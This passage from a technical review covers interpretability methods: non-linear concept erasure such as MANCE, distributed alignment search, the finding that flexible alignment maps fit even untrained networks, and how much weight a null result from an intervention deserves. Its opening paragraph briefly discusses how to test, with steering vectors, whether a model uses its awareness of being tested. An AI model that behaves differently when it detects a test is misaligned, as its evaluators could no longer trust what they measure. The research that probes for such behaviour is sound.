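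Hua and colleagues built their steering vector from the model as it was before the additional training. A vector from one version of a model can therefore still work after further training changes how the model uses the concept. Researchers could thus train a similar habit into a copy of the model under test and apply the same vector to both at the same strength. If steering removed the habit from the copy but didn't change the behaviour of the model under test, the null result would be less likely to be due to an ineffective vector. The model under test could still use its awareness of being tested through a different pathway, because the training would have taught the copy only one way of using it.

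## Non-linear interventions: what they recover and what their success proves

Researchers have built non-linear interventions for encodings that linear ones miss. Erasers remove what non-linear probes can read, and alignment maps use a flexible function to find a variable and swap its value. The erasers remove much of what LEACE leaves behind, as measured by probes. But a flexible enough alignment map can succeed even on a network with random weights, so its success is poor evidence that a network uses the variable.

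### Erasing more than the class means

LEACE makes the average representation equal for every value of a concept. A kernel method extends this to a larger set of features, such as products of coordinates, by computing the features of each representation and then erasing the concept from them linearly. In the example where $h = (a, b)$ and the concept is $z = ab$, the features could be $(a, b, ab)$. The class means differ only in the third feature, so the eraser returns $(a, b, 0)$.

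But the network's next layer takes $h$ as its input, not the features. No representation has the features $(a, b, 0)$ when $a$ and $b$ are each +1 or −1, because their product is never zero. A researcher can train probes on the erased features but can't run the rest of the network on them. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) describes a related limitation of Obliviator, which approximates a kernel's features and repeatedly projects out the directions that best predict the concept. Its output can have a different number of dimensions from the original representation, so researchers can't put it directly back into the model.

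The result also depends on the choice of features. Let $z = a_1a_2a_3$, where each $a_i$ is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. No single coordinate and no product of two coordinates correlates with $z$, so an eraser with a quadratic kernel would change nothing, while a probe with a cubic kernel could read $z$ perfectly. Gaussian kernels avoid this problem in theory, because two classes with equal means in their feature space must have the same distribution. But that space has infinitely many dimensions, and practical methods use a finite approximation.

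A linear edit can sometimes remove non-linear information. CovMatch, which Avitan and colleagues combine with LEACE, removes the two directions that best capture how the covariances of the two classes differ. In the $ab$ example, the covariance between $a$ and $b$ is +1 when $z = +1$ and −1 when $z = -1$. The difference between the two covariance matrices is largest along $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, so CovMatch removes both, which turns $(a, b)$ into $(0, 0)$ and destroys $a$ and $b$ along with $z$. This is an ordinary projection, but no linear probe would have found its directions.

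### How MANCE works

MANCE is a non-linear eraser that returns a vector of the original size. Avitan and colleagues assume that the representations of real inputs lie near a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space. They predict that an edit along this surface will do less damage to other concepts than an edit of equal effect in an arbitrary direction. The method works as follows:

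1. Train a small neural network as a probe for the concept.
2. For each representation $x$, find its nearest neighbours among the original representations, and compute the few directions along which these neighbours vary most.
3. Compute the gradient of the probe's output at $x$, which is the direction that changes the prediction fastest. Keep only the part that lies along the neighbours' directions, and give more weight to directions with more variation. Scale the result to length 1 and call it $u$.
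4. Replace $x$ with $x' = x - \lambda\,(x \cdot u)\,u$. Choose $\lambda$ so that $x$ moves by at most a fixed fraction of its average distance from its neighbours.
5. Repeat, and train a new probe every eight rounds, because a new probe may find information that the last one missed.

The direction $u$ depends on $x$, so different representations move in different directions and the edit is not a projection onto a fixed subspace.

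The formula in step 4 removes exactly the component along $u$ only when $\lambda = 1$. For example, if $x \cdot u$ is 0.2 and the limit allows a movement of 0.5, then $\lambda$ is 2.5 and the component changes from 0.2 to −0.3. In the experiments on language models, the average $\lambda$ for one version of MANCE was 29.31, so many steps probably reversed a component instead of deleting it. In a behavioural test, such an edit could partly act as a flip.

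### What probes can read afterwards

Avitan and colleagues tested MANCE on representations from the middle layers of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased sycophancy, gender and safety separately from each model's representations, which gave 39 combinations of model and concept. After each erasure, they trained a new non-linear probe and measured leakage, or how far the probe's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common label. They also measured the damage to a control concept, such as a person's profession when they erased gender.

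The table shows the average leakage in percentage points when accuracy on the control concept was allowed to fall by at most 1 or 5 points. The averages include only the combinations in which a method stayed within the limit. The fractions show how many of these combinations had leakage within half a point of zero. MANCE+ applies LEACE first, and MANCE++ applies both LEACE and CovMatch first.

| Method | Leakage, 1-point limit | Near zero / within limit | Leakage, 5-point limit | Near zero / within limit |
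|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5/38 | 18.6 | 5/39 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 14.1 | 7/38 | 13.7 | 8/39 |
| LEACE and CovMatch | 9.6 | 12/30 | 8.9 | 16/38 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13/39 | 4.0 | 13/39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 13/35 | 1.8 | 24/39 |
| MANCE+ | 1.4 | 23/38 | 0.7 | 29/39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19/33 | 0.0 | 34/38 |

The first row shows that the gap between linear and non-linear erasure occurs in language models, not just in constructed examples. The gap varies between concepts. Avitan and colleagues report that linear methods already erased sycophancy successfully. If sycophancy contributed no leakage, the average leakage for gender and safety after LEACE was about 28 points.

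Adding CovMatch roughly halved the leakage that remained after LEACE, so much of that leakage lay in directions that a projection could remove. But the extra projection also did more damage, exceeding the 1-point limit in nine combinations, compared with one for LEACE alone.

Erasure was hardest when the concept was closely correlated with the control. For gender, MANCE++ eliminated leakage in 3 of the 13 models under the 1-point limit and in 12 under the 5-point limit. In tests on celebrity photos, LEACE left only 4 to 7 points of leakage. When the controls were the five attributes most correlated with the erased one, MANCE++ stayed within a 1-point limit for 19 of 40 attributes and within a 3-point limit for 34.

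The lowest leakage figures are probably somewhat optimistic. An iterative method produces a series of edits, and the researchers reported whichever edit within the limit had the lowest leakage on the test data. With 2,400 test examples, a probe's accuracy has a standard error of about 1 point, so the best of many steps can look better than it is. LEACE has only one step, so its figure doesn't benefit from this selection.

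The figures for Obliviator are also uncertain because two tables in the paper disagree. Obliviator is within the 1-point limit for 13 of the 39 combinations in one table and for all 39 in the other.

A version of MANCE without the surface constraint left 5.7 to 10.0 points of leakage and stayed within the 1-point limit in only 20 combinations. Avitan and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis. But this version also used $\lambda = 29.31$ for every representation and dropped the individual limits on movement, so a representation with a large component along the gradient could move much too far. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the benefit comes from staying near the surface and how much from limiting each step.

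The test probe was a small neural network, like the probes that MANCE uses for erasure. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't guarantee complete erasure. A different kind of probe might still detect the concept, as a kernel classifier did in the earlier case where small neural networks performed at chance.

### From probes to behaviour

To find out whether a linear null result was a false negative, a researcher would have to put the non-linearly erased representations back into the network and see whether its behaviour changed. Avitan and colleagues tested their erased representations only with probes. So did d_model, an organisation that trains language-model agents to do interpretability research. In 2026, it asked such agents to invent new erasers and reported that the new erasers beat LEACE against non-linear probes while doing no more damage to other information. An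 agent could meet this target either by removing the concept or by making the concept hard for the probe to learn.

A reader's comment on d_model's post comes closer to the behavioural test. In ESM-2, a protein language model, the reader first removed the difference between the class means for helices and strands, two kinds of protein structure. An edit modelled on a quadratic version of LEACE then lowered the likelihood of the correct amino acid by 2%. The reader concluded that the model uses the shape of the classes, not just their means. But the reader didn't report the effect of the linear edit or of a random control, so the comment doesn't establish that the quadratic edit had an effect where the linear one had none.

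Even a clear effect would be harder to interpret than one after LEACE. In the $ab$ example, $a$ and $b$ together carry two bits, and an eraser that removes all information about $ab$ can keep at most one bit. If the network used $a$ to predict one word and $b$ to predict another, its predictions would get worse even if it never computed $ab$.

Restoring the true label, as Elazar and colleagues did in their selectivity control, would not reveal the problem. If the eraser had kept $a$, a retrained layer could compute $b = za$ from $a$ and the restored label $z$. Accuracy would then recover, and the loss of $b$ would be mistaken for the loss of the concept.

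A null result after non-linear erasure would be stronger evidence than one after LEACE, because the edit removes more of the information that later layers could read. It could still be a false negative if the network had another copy of that information at a different token, or if later layers absorbed the change. MANCE may be especially prone to the second problem because it keeps representations close to real ones, which are surrounded by plateaus where edits have little effect.

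### Distributed alignment search

A researcher can also search directly for an edit that changes a variable's value. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues developed, starts with a hypothesised algorithm for the task. Sutter and colleagues test this method on a task with four vectors, $x_1$ to $x_4$, of four numbers each. The network must answer "true" if $x_1 = x_2$ and $x_3 = x_4$ are both true or both false. One algorithm computes each equality separately and then compares the results, so its variables are $e_1$ (whether $x_1 = x_2$) and $e_2$ (whether $x_3 = x_4$).

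The method looks for these variables with an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that turns a representation into a new set of coordinates. The researcher assigns some of these coordinates to each variable. To change $e_1$, the researcher copies its coordinates from a second input, whose representation is $h^*$, and converts the result back:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big((I - D)\,\phi(h) + D\,\phi(h^*)\big).$$

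The matrix $D$ selects the coordinates assigned to $e_1$. The rest of the network then runs on $h'$. Its output should match the algorithm's output when $e_1$ has the value from the second input and everything else stays the same. Gradient descent adjusts $\phi$ to make the outputs match as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new test cases in which the outputs match.

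The original method uses a linear map, $\phi(h) = Wh$, where $W$ is an orthogonal matrix. The formula then becomes

$$h' = h + W^\top D W\,(h^* - h),$$

which is the familiar swap of one component along a subspace. The difference is that distributed alignment search chooses the subspace by the effect of the swap on the output, not with a linear probe.

A linear swap can change a concept that no linear probe can read. In the $ab$ example, the network computes $|a + b|$, which is 2 when $z = +1$ and 0 when $z = -1$. A swap along $(1, 1)$ replaces $a + b$ with its value from the other input, so the network always produces the output for the other input's $z$. LEACE and a linear probe would both miss this direction. A null result from linear distributed alignment search therefore rules out more than a null result from a probe-based method does.

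A linear swap along one direction can still fail. Suppose the network instead computes $(|a + b| - |a - b|)/2$, which also equals $ab$. If $z$ is −1 in the edited input and +1 in the other, a swap along $(1, 1)$ makes both absolute values 2, so the output is 0 instead of +1. The non-linear map $\phi(a, b) = (ab,\, b)$ avoids this failure, because copying its first coordinate from the other input gives the correct product in either network.

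Requiring $W$ to be orthogonal can also cause a false negative. In the earlier example with $h = (c + n,\, n)$, suppose $c = 1$ and $n = -1$, so $h = (0, -1)$. An orthogonal swap along $(1, -1)$ that changes $c$ to $-1$ gives $(-1, 0)$, whose second coordinate no longer equals $n$. If the output also depends on $n$, the output may be wrong. The linear but non-orthogonal map $\phi(h) = (h_1 - h_2,\, h_2)$ would separate $c$ from $n$ exactly.

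### The third layer of the equality network

Sutter and colleagues repeated the search with reversible networks as alignment maps. A reversible network splits a vector into two halves and adds to each half a non-linear function of the other:

$$y_1 = x_1 + F(x_2), \qquad y_2 = x_2 + G(y_1).$$

Subtracting the same functions in reverse order recovers the input exactly, however complicated $F$ and $G$ are. Adding layers makes the map more powerful.

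The equality network had three layers of 16 numbers each and was over 99% accurate. The interchange intervention accuracy for the two equality variables fell substantially at the third layer with linear maps, but stayed close to perfect at all three layers with a ten-layer non-linear map. This could mean that the third layer encodes the two equalities non-linearly and that the linear test produced a false negative.

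That conclusion doesn't follow, because only a linear map and a softmax come after the third layer in the network as Sutter and colleagues define it. After a linear swap, the score for "true" minus the score for "false" is a sum $\alpha + \beta$. Here $\alpha$ depends only on the input that supplies $e_1$, and $\beta$ depends on the rest. The sum should be positive when $e_1$ and $e_2$ match and negative when they differ. With T for true and F for false, this requires

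$$\alpha_T + \beta_T > 0, \quad \alpha_F + \beta_F > 0, \quad \alpha_T + \beta_F < 0, \quad \alpha_F + \beta_T < 0.$$

The first two sums add up to the same total as the last two, so the four conditions can't all hold. A linear swap at this layer can be right in at most three of the four cases, or 75% of the time if the cases are equally common.

The non-linear map succeeds because the map itself can compare $e_1$ with $e_2$. When $\phi^{-1}$ converts the mixed coordinates back into a representation, it can produce one that already contains the answer. The network can't make the comparison after this point, because its remaining step is linear. The linear test's null result therefore correctly indicated that the network no longer uses the two equalities as separate variables, and the success of the non-linear map was misleading.

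### Alignment with untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also tested the maps on untrained networks. On an equality network with random weights, the most complex map reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% at the first layer. The network wasn't computing equality in any useful sense, so most of that accuracy must have come from the map.

They found the same thing in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. In the indirect object identification task, the model reads a text such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The researchers intervened at the middle layer and assigned half the coordinates to this variable.

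With non-linear maps, models of every size reached 100% at random initialisation. The maps also aligned the fully trained 31M and 70M models with the algorithm, although these models never learned the task. Their scores were lower than before training, and Sutter and colleagues suggest this is because small models' representations become less varied late in training, which makes the necessary information harder for the map to reach.

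The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage, including before any training. One- and two-layer maps reached 100% only later in training, and linear maps scored close to 100% only on the fully trained model. The linear score followed the model's own accuracy much more closely but sometimes exceeded it, so even a linear map may have learned part of the task.

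A failure with a non-linear map isn't conclusive either, because the map may not have trained properly. On the smallest untrained Pythia model, the map's error stayed flat between training steps 4,000 and 6,000, then suddenly dropped. If the researchers had stopped at step 6,000, they would have recorded a failure. They also found no alignment in one of five 410M models trained from different random seeds, although that model had learned the task. They suspect the map needed better training settings.

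### Why any algorithm can fit any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that a perfect alignment map always exists under five assumptions:

1. It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
2. The network gives different inputs different representations at every layer.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some representation at that layer makes the network choose that output without a tie.
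4. The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task correctly on every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights and unlimited numerical precision almost surely satisfy the second assumption. They found no violations when they tested the equality network on 1.28 million inputs. The third assumption can fail in theory, since a language model may be unable to give some tokens the highest probability, but earlier work found that this is rare in practice.

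The proof builds a map that works as a lookup table. Suppose there are two prompts:

- In prompt 1, the names are Juana and Kristi, and Kristi is the giver. The answer is "Juana".
- In prompt 2, the names are Maria and Paul, and Maria is the giver. The answer is "Paul".

Let $\phi$ map the representation of prompt 1 to $(1, 1)$ and that of prompt 2 to $(2, 2)$, with the first coordinate assigned to the algorithm's variable. Each coordinate alone identifies the prompt. This is possible for any list of inputs, because there are enough real numbers to give each input its own.

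Copying the variable from prompt 2 into prompt 1 gives the code $(2, 1)$. According to the algorithm, the first person named in prompt 1 is now the giver, so the answer should be "Kristi". No real prompt has the code $(2, 1)$, so the map can send it to any unused representation, and it sends it to one that makes the network output "Kristi".

The map can do this for every pair of prompts and still be invertible. By the third assumption, at least one representation produces each answer. Because the network is continuous, all representations in a small region around that one produce the same answer. The region contains more points than there are mixed codes, so each mixed code can have its own representation. For algorithms with variables in several layers, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to carry earlier variables forward.

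In this construction, the map identifies both prompts, looks up the algorithm's answer and selects a representation that produces it, so the network doesn't need to compute the algorithm's variable. A perfect score from an unrestricted map is therefore as uninformative as a null result from a linear edit that might have missed the concept. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

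The fifth assumption ensures that the network answers correctly when nothing is swapped. The untrained language models violate it but still reached 100%, which is possible because the test almost always copies coordinates from a different prompt. The resulting code mixes coordinates from different prompts, and the map can send it to a representation that produces the correct answer, regardless of what the network would output without the intervention.

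The theorem proves only that such a map exists, not that gradient descent can find it from limited data. It also depends on choosing the map to produce the algorithm's outputs, so it doesn't apply directly to erasers such as MANCE, which use the concept's labels but never the network's outputs. Positive results from these erasers are open to doubt because erasing the concept may also damage other information, not because the eraser could have solved the task itself.

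### Attempts to rule out a lookup table

A lookup table should fail on inputs it has never seen, so generalisation is one possible test. In the main language-model experiment, Sutter and colleagues used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names could appear in both. When the names also differed, no map worked on the untrained 410M model. On the trained model, the non-linear map still scored 100%, and the linear map scored reasonably high. This is good evidence that the trained model contributed something the untrained model did not.

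However, the result depends on how the test inputs differ from the training inputs. In the equality experiments, the test vectors were new random draws, and the map on the untrained network still scored over 80%. A map that has learned the algorithm, rather than a list of cases, can generalise even if the network has not learned it. New names probably worked as a test because a map can't easily learn how an untrained model represents names that were not in the map's training data.

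Another option is to limit the map's complexity. The theorem allows maps of any complexity, but maps used in practice have limited capacity. Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm whose only variable is a copy of the first vector, $x_1$. Even the non-linear map scored around 50%. It matched over 99% of the training cases when given only 1,000, but reached no more than 55% when given 1.28 million. It therefore had enough capacity to memorise a small set but not to fit this algorithm in general.

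Deciding where to set the limit is difficult. Researchers faced the same question with probes, since a powerful probe can learn a task that the network does not perform. They proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or measuring how much information it takes to describe the probe and its errors. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these proposals settled the debate. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe the network encodes the relevant features linearly, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity.

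An untrained network provides a baseline for the trained network's score. With unrestricted names, this comparison would have been useless for the eight-layer map, which scored close to 100% on both the trained and untrained versions of the largest model. For the two smallest models, it would even have made it look as if training had removed the algorithm. The baseline is informative only when the map fails on the untrained network, as it did with new names.

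A difference between the two networks still doesn't prove that the trained one uses the variable. Training could make the names and their order easier to read from the middle layer, and the map could then compute the variable from them. At the third layer of the well-trained equality network, for example, a map succeeds by making a comparison that the network has already completed.

Non-linear edits are more convincing when their form comes from a specific hypothesis. In the small recurrent networks with magnitude codes, the edit worked well only when its scale could shrink exponentially from one position to the next. An edit that could solve the task by itself would not have depended so strongly on that detail. The non-linear edits to Othello-GPT had a different safeguard. Li and colleagues chose them with a probe trained on the contents of the board, not on legal moves, so the network's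 later layers had to turn the edited board into the correct predictions.

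## How much a given null result should count

A negative medical test is reassuring only if the test usually detects the disease in people who have it. Similarly, a null result from a linear intervention is evidence that a network doesn't use a concept only if the intervention would probably have had an effect on a network that did. Researchers can estimate this probability, and several checks can raise it.

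### What a null result does to a probability

The sensitivity of an intervention, $s$, is the probability that it changes behaviour more than the control does if the network uses the concept. The false-positive rate, $f$, is the probability of such a change if the network does not use the concept. Non-linear encodings, second copies, later repair and unresponsive measures all lower the sensitivity. Let $p$ be the probability of use that the researcher assumed before the experiment (the prior). After a null result, Bayes' rule gives

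$$P(\text{use} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)},$$

and after a positive result it gives

$$P(\text{use} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}.$$

With a prior of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the probabilities of use are:

| Sensitivity | After a null result | After a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 60% | 30% | 92% |
| 10% | 49% | 67% |

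A null result is as informative as a positive one when the intervention's sensitivity is 95%, but at a sensitivity of 10% it lowers the probability that the network uses the feature by only about one percentage point.

The last row also shows that positive results are not always reliable. Suppose researchers test 1,000 concepts and the network uses 500 of them. An intervention with a sensitivity of 10% detects 50 of these and wrongly flags 25 of the others, so a third of its positive results are false. A positive result usually counts for more than a null result, but how much more varies.

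A lower false-positive rate $f$ strengthens positive results as evidence much more than null ones. If $f$ falls from 5% to 0.5% while the sensitivity stays at 10%, a positive result raises the probability of use to 95% instead of 67%, but a null result still leaves it at 47%. Dormant pathways or collateral damage could increase $f$ to 30%, and a positive result would then raise the probability to only 67%, even at a sensitivity of 60%.

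The probability of use after a null result also depends on the prior. At a sensitivity of 60%, a null result lowers a prior of 90% to 79%, and a prior of 10% to about 4%.

Repeating an experiment adds less evidence when the repeats can fail for the same reason. Five independent null results at a sensitivity of 60% would lower the probability that the network uses the concept from 50% to about 1%. But if the network encodes the concept non-linearly at all five layers tested, all five experiments fail for that reason. If the outcomes always agree, five null results lower the probability only to about 30%, the same as one would.

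An intervention's sensitivity also depends on the claim being tested. Editing the last layer may be a very sensitive test of whether the final step uses a concept, but a very insensitive test of whether any part of the network does.

### Estimating the sensitivity

The direct way to estimate sensitivity is to apply the same intervention to several concepts the network is known to use and count how often it has an effect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) did something similar with sparse autoencoder features in Pythia language models, each active mostly before one particular token. The test subtracted the feature from the residual stream and checked whether this worsened the model's predictions of that token more than its predictions of others. In four combinations of model and layer, the test detected 79%, 100%, 55% and 7% of the positive controls. Some controls moved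 the loss in the wrong direction, and the paper relied on the control only in the two settings where this was rare.

The same procedure can be highly sensitive at one layer and nearly useless at another, so success elsewhere in the network is a poor substitute for a control at the layer that gave the null result.

Sensitivity also affects how to interpret a count of null results. In the same study, 45% of 405 features passed the test, compared with 0.5% of matched controls. If a share $q$ of the features really had the effect, the expected share of positive results would be $r = qs + (1-q)f$, so

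$$q = \frac{r - f}{s - f}.$$

At a sensitivity of 60%, for example, a pass rate of 45% would mean that about 75% of the features had the effect, so most of those that failed would be false negatives.

Estimates from a few controls are imprecise. If an intervention detects 8 of 10 known concepts, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 44% to 97%. With a prior of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the probability that the network uses a concept despite a null result could then be anywhere from 3% to 37%. The sensitivity estimate is probably also too high, because researchers tend to know about the concepts that are easiest to detect. Training a copy of the network to use a concept, as in the experiment with type hints, gives a control that doesn't depend on earlier detection.

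Researchers can estimate the false-positive rate with random edits, but they need many. An edit with no special effect would beat all ten random edits by luck one time in eleven. Huang drew 1,000 control sets of attention heads and measured the effects on data not used to select the heads. Random edits don't reveal false positives caused by a concept correlated with the target.

### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

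An intervention can be sensitive only if it changes the encoding of the concept. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured how well six methods do this in BERT. They used sentences from Wikipedia such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the model has to choose between "lock" and "locks". The target concept was the number (singular or plural) of the subject, "boy", and the edit was supposed to leave the number of the noun just before the verb, "keys", unchanged.

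They judged the edits with validation probes, small neural networks trained on different sentences from those used to train the probes that guided the edits. In the validation probes' training data, the grammatical numbers of the two nouns were independent, so one noun's number did not help a probe predict the other's. On unedited final-layer representations, the validation probes were 99.4% accurate for the subject and 88.4% accurate for the other noun.

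Completeness measures how close the probe's prediction for the target concept is to the intended one. Let $\delta$ be the total variation distance between two probability distributions. For a two-valued concept, this is the absolute difference between the probabilities they assign to either value. For a counterfactual edit, completeness is $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is the distance between the probe's prediction and a distribution that assigns probability 1 to the new value. If the edit should make the subject plural and the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9.

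For an erasure, the intended prediction gives every value the same probability. With $k$ possible values, completeness is

$$1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta.$$

If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.9, then $\delta = 0.4$ and completeness is only 0.2.

Selectivity measures how little the edit changes the probe's prediction for the other concept. It is $1 - \delta/m$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the predictions before and after the edit and $m$ is the largest change possible. If the edit lowers the probe's probability of "plural" for "keys" from 0.9 to 0.6, selectivity is $1 - 0.3/0.9 = 0.67$.

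Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness $C$ and selectivity $S$, or $2CS/(C+S)$. An edit that changes nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is zero.

The table shows the scores at BERT's last layer, with each method at the strength that gave it the highest reliability. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack use the gradient of a non-linear probe to move the representation, while limiting how much each number in it can change. RLACE looks for a subspace whose removal leaves a linear probe with as little information as possible.

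| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Non-linear, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Non-linear, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Non-linear, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Iterative nullspace projection | Linear, erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
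| RLACE | Linear, erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and iterative nullspace projection used the same classifiers, so the large difference in completeness comes from AlterRep flipping the component instead of deleting it. After iterative nullspace projection, the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average.

All three non-linear methods were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, but AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The two erasers were the least reliable at nearly every layer. The order was the same with linear validation probes, so the non-linear methods' advantage in the earlier layers was not merely a result of using non-linear validation probes.

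Canby and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may encode the concept less linearly, but they don't claim to have confirmed or refuted the linear representation hypothesis. A null result from a linear edit in the first nine layers should therefore count for less than one from an edit in the last three.

More complete edits to BERT's last layer generally reduced its accuracy more. BERT originally chose the right verb form 98.62% of the time, and AlterRep made it choose the wrong form almost every time at most strengths. If BERT uses the subject's number to choose the verb form, methods with low completeness are more likely to produce false negatives.

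The low scores for erasure may partly reflect how the study measured completeness. The validation probes were not trained on erased representations, and Canby and colleagues point out that no real sentence has a subject without number. A probe may therefore respond unpredictably to such a vector. If a probe had no information about the subject, it might output the frequency of singular subjects in its training data, about 70%, and completeness would then be 0.6 instead of 1. That alone can't explain scores near 0.3, but unpredictable responses to unfamiliar vectors might.

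The study's reliability scores can't serve as sensitivities in Bayes' rule, though its ranking of methods is a useful starting point. A validation probe can register a perfect edit while the network uses another copy of the concept or later layers compensate for the change. The study measured selectivity on only one other concept, so an edit could score well and still damage many others. It also tested only one small model on one grammatical task, and it did not measure behaviour after edits to earlier layers.

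### Checks that strengthen a null result

A positive control applies the same intervention to a concept that the network is known to use. If behaviour changes, this largely rules out faulty code, a generally ineffective method and an unresponsive measure as explanations for the null result. The control should use the same network, layer, tokens and intervention strength, and remove a similar number of directions. A successful control can't rule out that the network encodes the target concept differently from the control concept.

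Non-linear probes on the edited representations can detect information that a linear eraser left behind, and probes at later layers can detect whether the network has rebuilt what the eraser removed. For a counterfactual edit, these probes must be independent of the probe that guided the edit.

Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, explain why this check matters most in the early and middle layers, where a network doesn't need to make classes linearly separable. Their extreme example of a probe that learns the task itself is a language model trained to write captions from the output of a frozen image encoder. The language model, not the encoder, writes the captions. So if a probe finds the concept after an edit, the null result is still ambiguous.

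Increasing the strength of an edit in both directions tests whether it was too weak to cross a threshold or leave a plateau. *Lagged Coupling* (2026), which compares when representations become readable with when they start to affect behaviour, defends its null results by showing that the effect stayed flat across the range of strengths.

A flat curve of effect against edit strength is convincing only if it covers a wide enough range of strengths. One natural upper limit is the strength at which the edit begins to disturb unrelated inputs. When Ravfogel and colleagues varied the strength of AlterRep, errors on control sentences began to rise at $\alpha = 6$ and rose more clearly at $\alpha = 8$. If an edit has no effect on the target behaviour even near that limit, the null result is unlikely to be due to the edit being too weak.

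Editing every layer, and every token that could carry the concept, makes it less likely that a copy of the concept bypasses the edit or that a later layer rebuilds it. The extra edits also do more damage to the network, which makes a null result stronger evidence but a positive result harder to interpret.

Applying LEACE just before a linear readout rules out non-linear encodings and absorption by later layers as explanations for a null result, but only for the network's last step.

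**A bound on the effect.** A result may fail to reach statistical significance only because there was too little data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends setting a range around zero, before the experiment, within which an effect would be too small to matter. An equivalence test then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within that range. At the usual 5% level, this test uses a 90% interval.

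Suppose an erasure changes accuracy by −0.2 points relative to the control, with a standard error of 0.3. The 90% interval runs from about −0.7 to +0.3. This supports a claim that the erasure lowers accuracy by less than 1 point, but not that it lowers accuracy by less than half a point.

Researchers can also report the tightest margin their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what language models can report about their own computation. With over 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect could be statistically significant, so the margin was more informative than the significance test.

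A null result with a wide margin of error should count as inconclusive. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) treats one of its replications this way because the data could exclude only effects beyond ±0.427. It also reports the smallest effect that each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting, which is about 2.8 standard errors. In *Lagged Coupling*, the smallest detectable effect grew from 0.00398 in a model with 160 million parameters to 0.0328 in one with 12 billion. An effect must therefore be about eight times as large for a null result to exclude it in the largest model as in the smallest.

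Collecting more data doesn't help if the edit missed the concept. Suppose that, if the network uses the concept, an intervention has a 50% chance of reaching the encoding it uses. If the intervention reaches it, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and if it doesn't, there is a 5% chance of a false alarm. The sensitivity is then $0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 42.5\%$, and a null result lowers the probability that the network uses the concept from 50% to 38%. Unlimited data would raise the 80% to 100%, but a null result would still only lower the probability to 33%. The researcher would learn more here from a better edit than from more test sentences.

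*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for tests of whether language models' explanations draw on the causes of their answers, under which a negative result means only "not established" for the particular intervention, location, measure and strength. The rule is a sensible default when the sensitivity is unknown. But it discards information when researchers have measured a high sensitivity, since a null result at 95% sensitivity is real evidence against use.

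### Three published null results

The table shows how these checks apply to the null results for phrase boundaries (Elazar and colleagues), AlterRep outside BERT-base's middle layers (Ravfogel and colleagues) and syntax in the question-answering model (Tucker and colleagues, 2021).

| Check | Phrase boundaries, last layer | AlterRep outside layers 5–8 | Question-answering BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
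| Positive control | Partial: erasing part of speech had an effect, but removed 264 directions instead of 22 or 36 | Partial: the same edit worked at layers 5–8 | Partial: similar edits worked on a different BERT model |
| Non-linear probe after the edit | No | No | Partial: the edited parse trees looked right, but no independent probe confirmed them |
| Sweep of strength | No: erasure has no strength setting | Yes | No: each edit ran until the probe's error stopped falling |
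| Several layers at once | Not needed: no later layer could undo the edit | No, and only one token | No |
| Edit before a linear readout | Nearly: the prediction head probably has a non-linear step | Nearly, at layer 12 only | At the last layer only, with an edit that could miss a second copy |
| Bound on the effect | No | Partial: error bars, but no stated margin | No: significance tests only |

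The phrase-boundary result is moderate evidence that BERT's prediction head doesn't use phrase boundaries when the word is visible. This was already likely, because the task hardly requires them. The result is very weak evidence that BERT never uses them.

AlterRep's null results were already weaker evidence in early layers, where later attention could undo the edit, and Canby and colleagues also found linear edits less reliable in those layers. For the last layer, their experiment provides a positive control that the original study lacked. AlterRep nearly always reversed BERT's choice of verb form there, so the method and the measure can both work at that layer. But the control edit targeted the subject's number rather than clause boundaries, so it can't show that the boundary edit changed the right directions.

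The question-answering null result had the weakest support, and Tucker and colleagues overturned it with dropout probes in their 2022 follow-up. Only three of the four types of probe had worked in the 2021 positive control, so we generously set the sensitivity at 75%. We count the four probes as one test because they shared training data and an editing procedure. Assuming a false-positive rate of 5%, the null result should have lowered a researcher's probability that the model used syntax from 50% to 21%, or from 90% to 70%.
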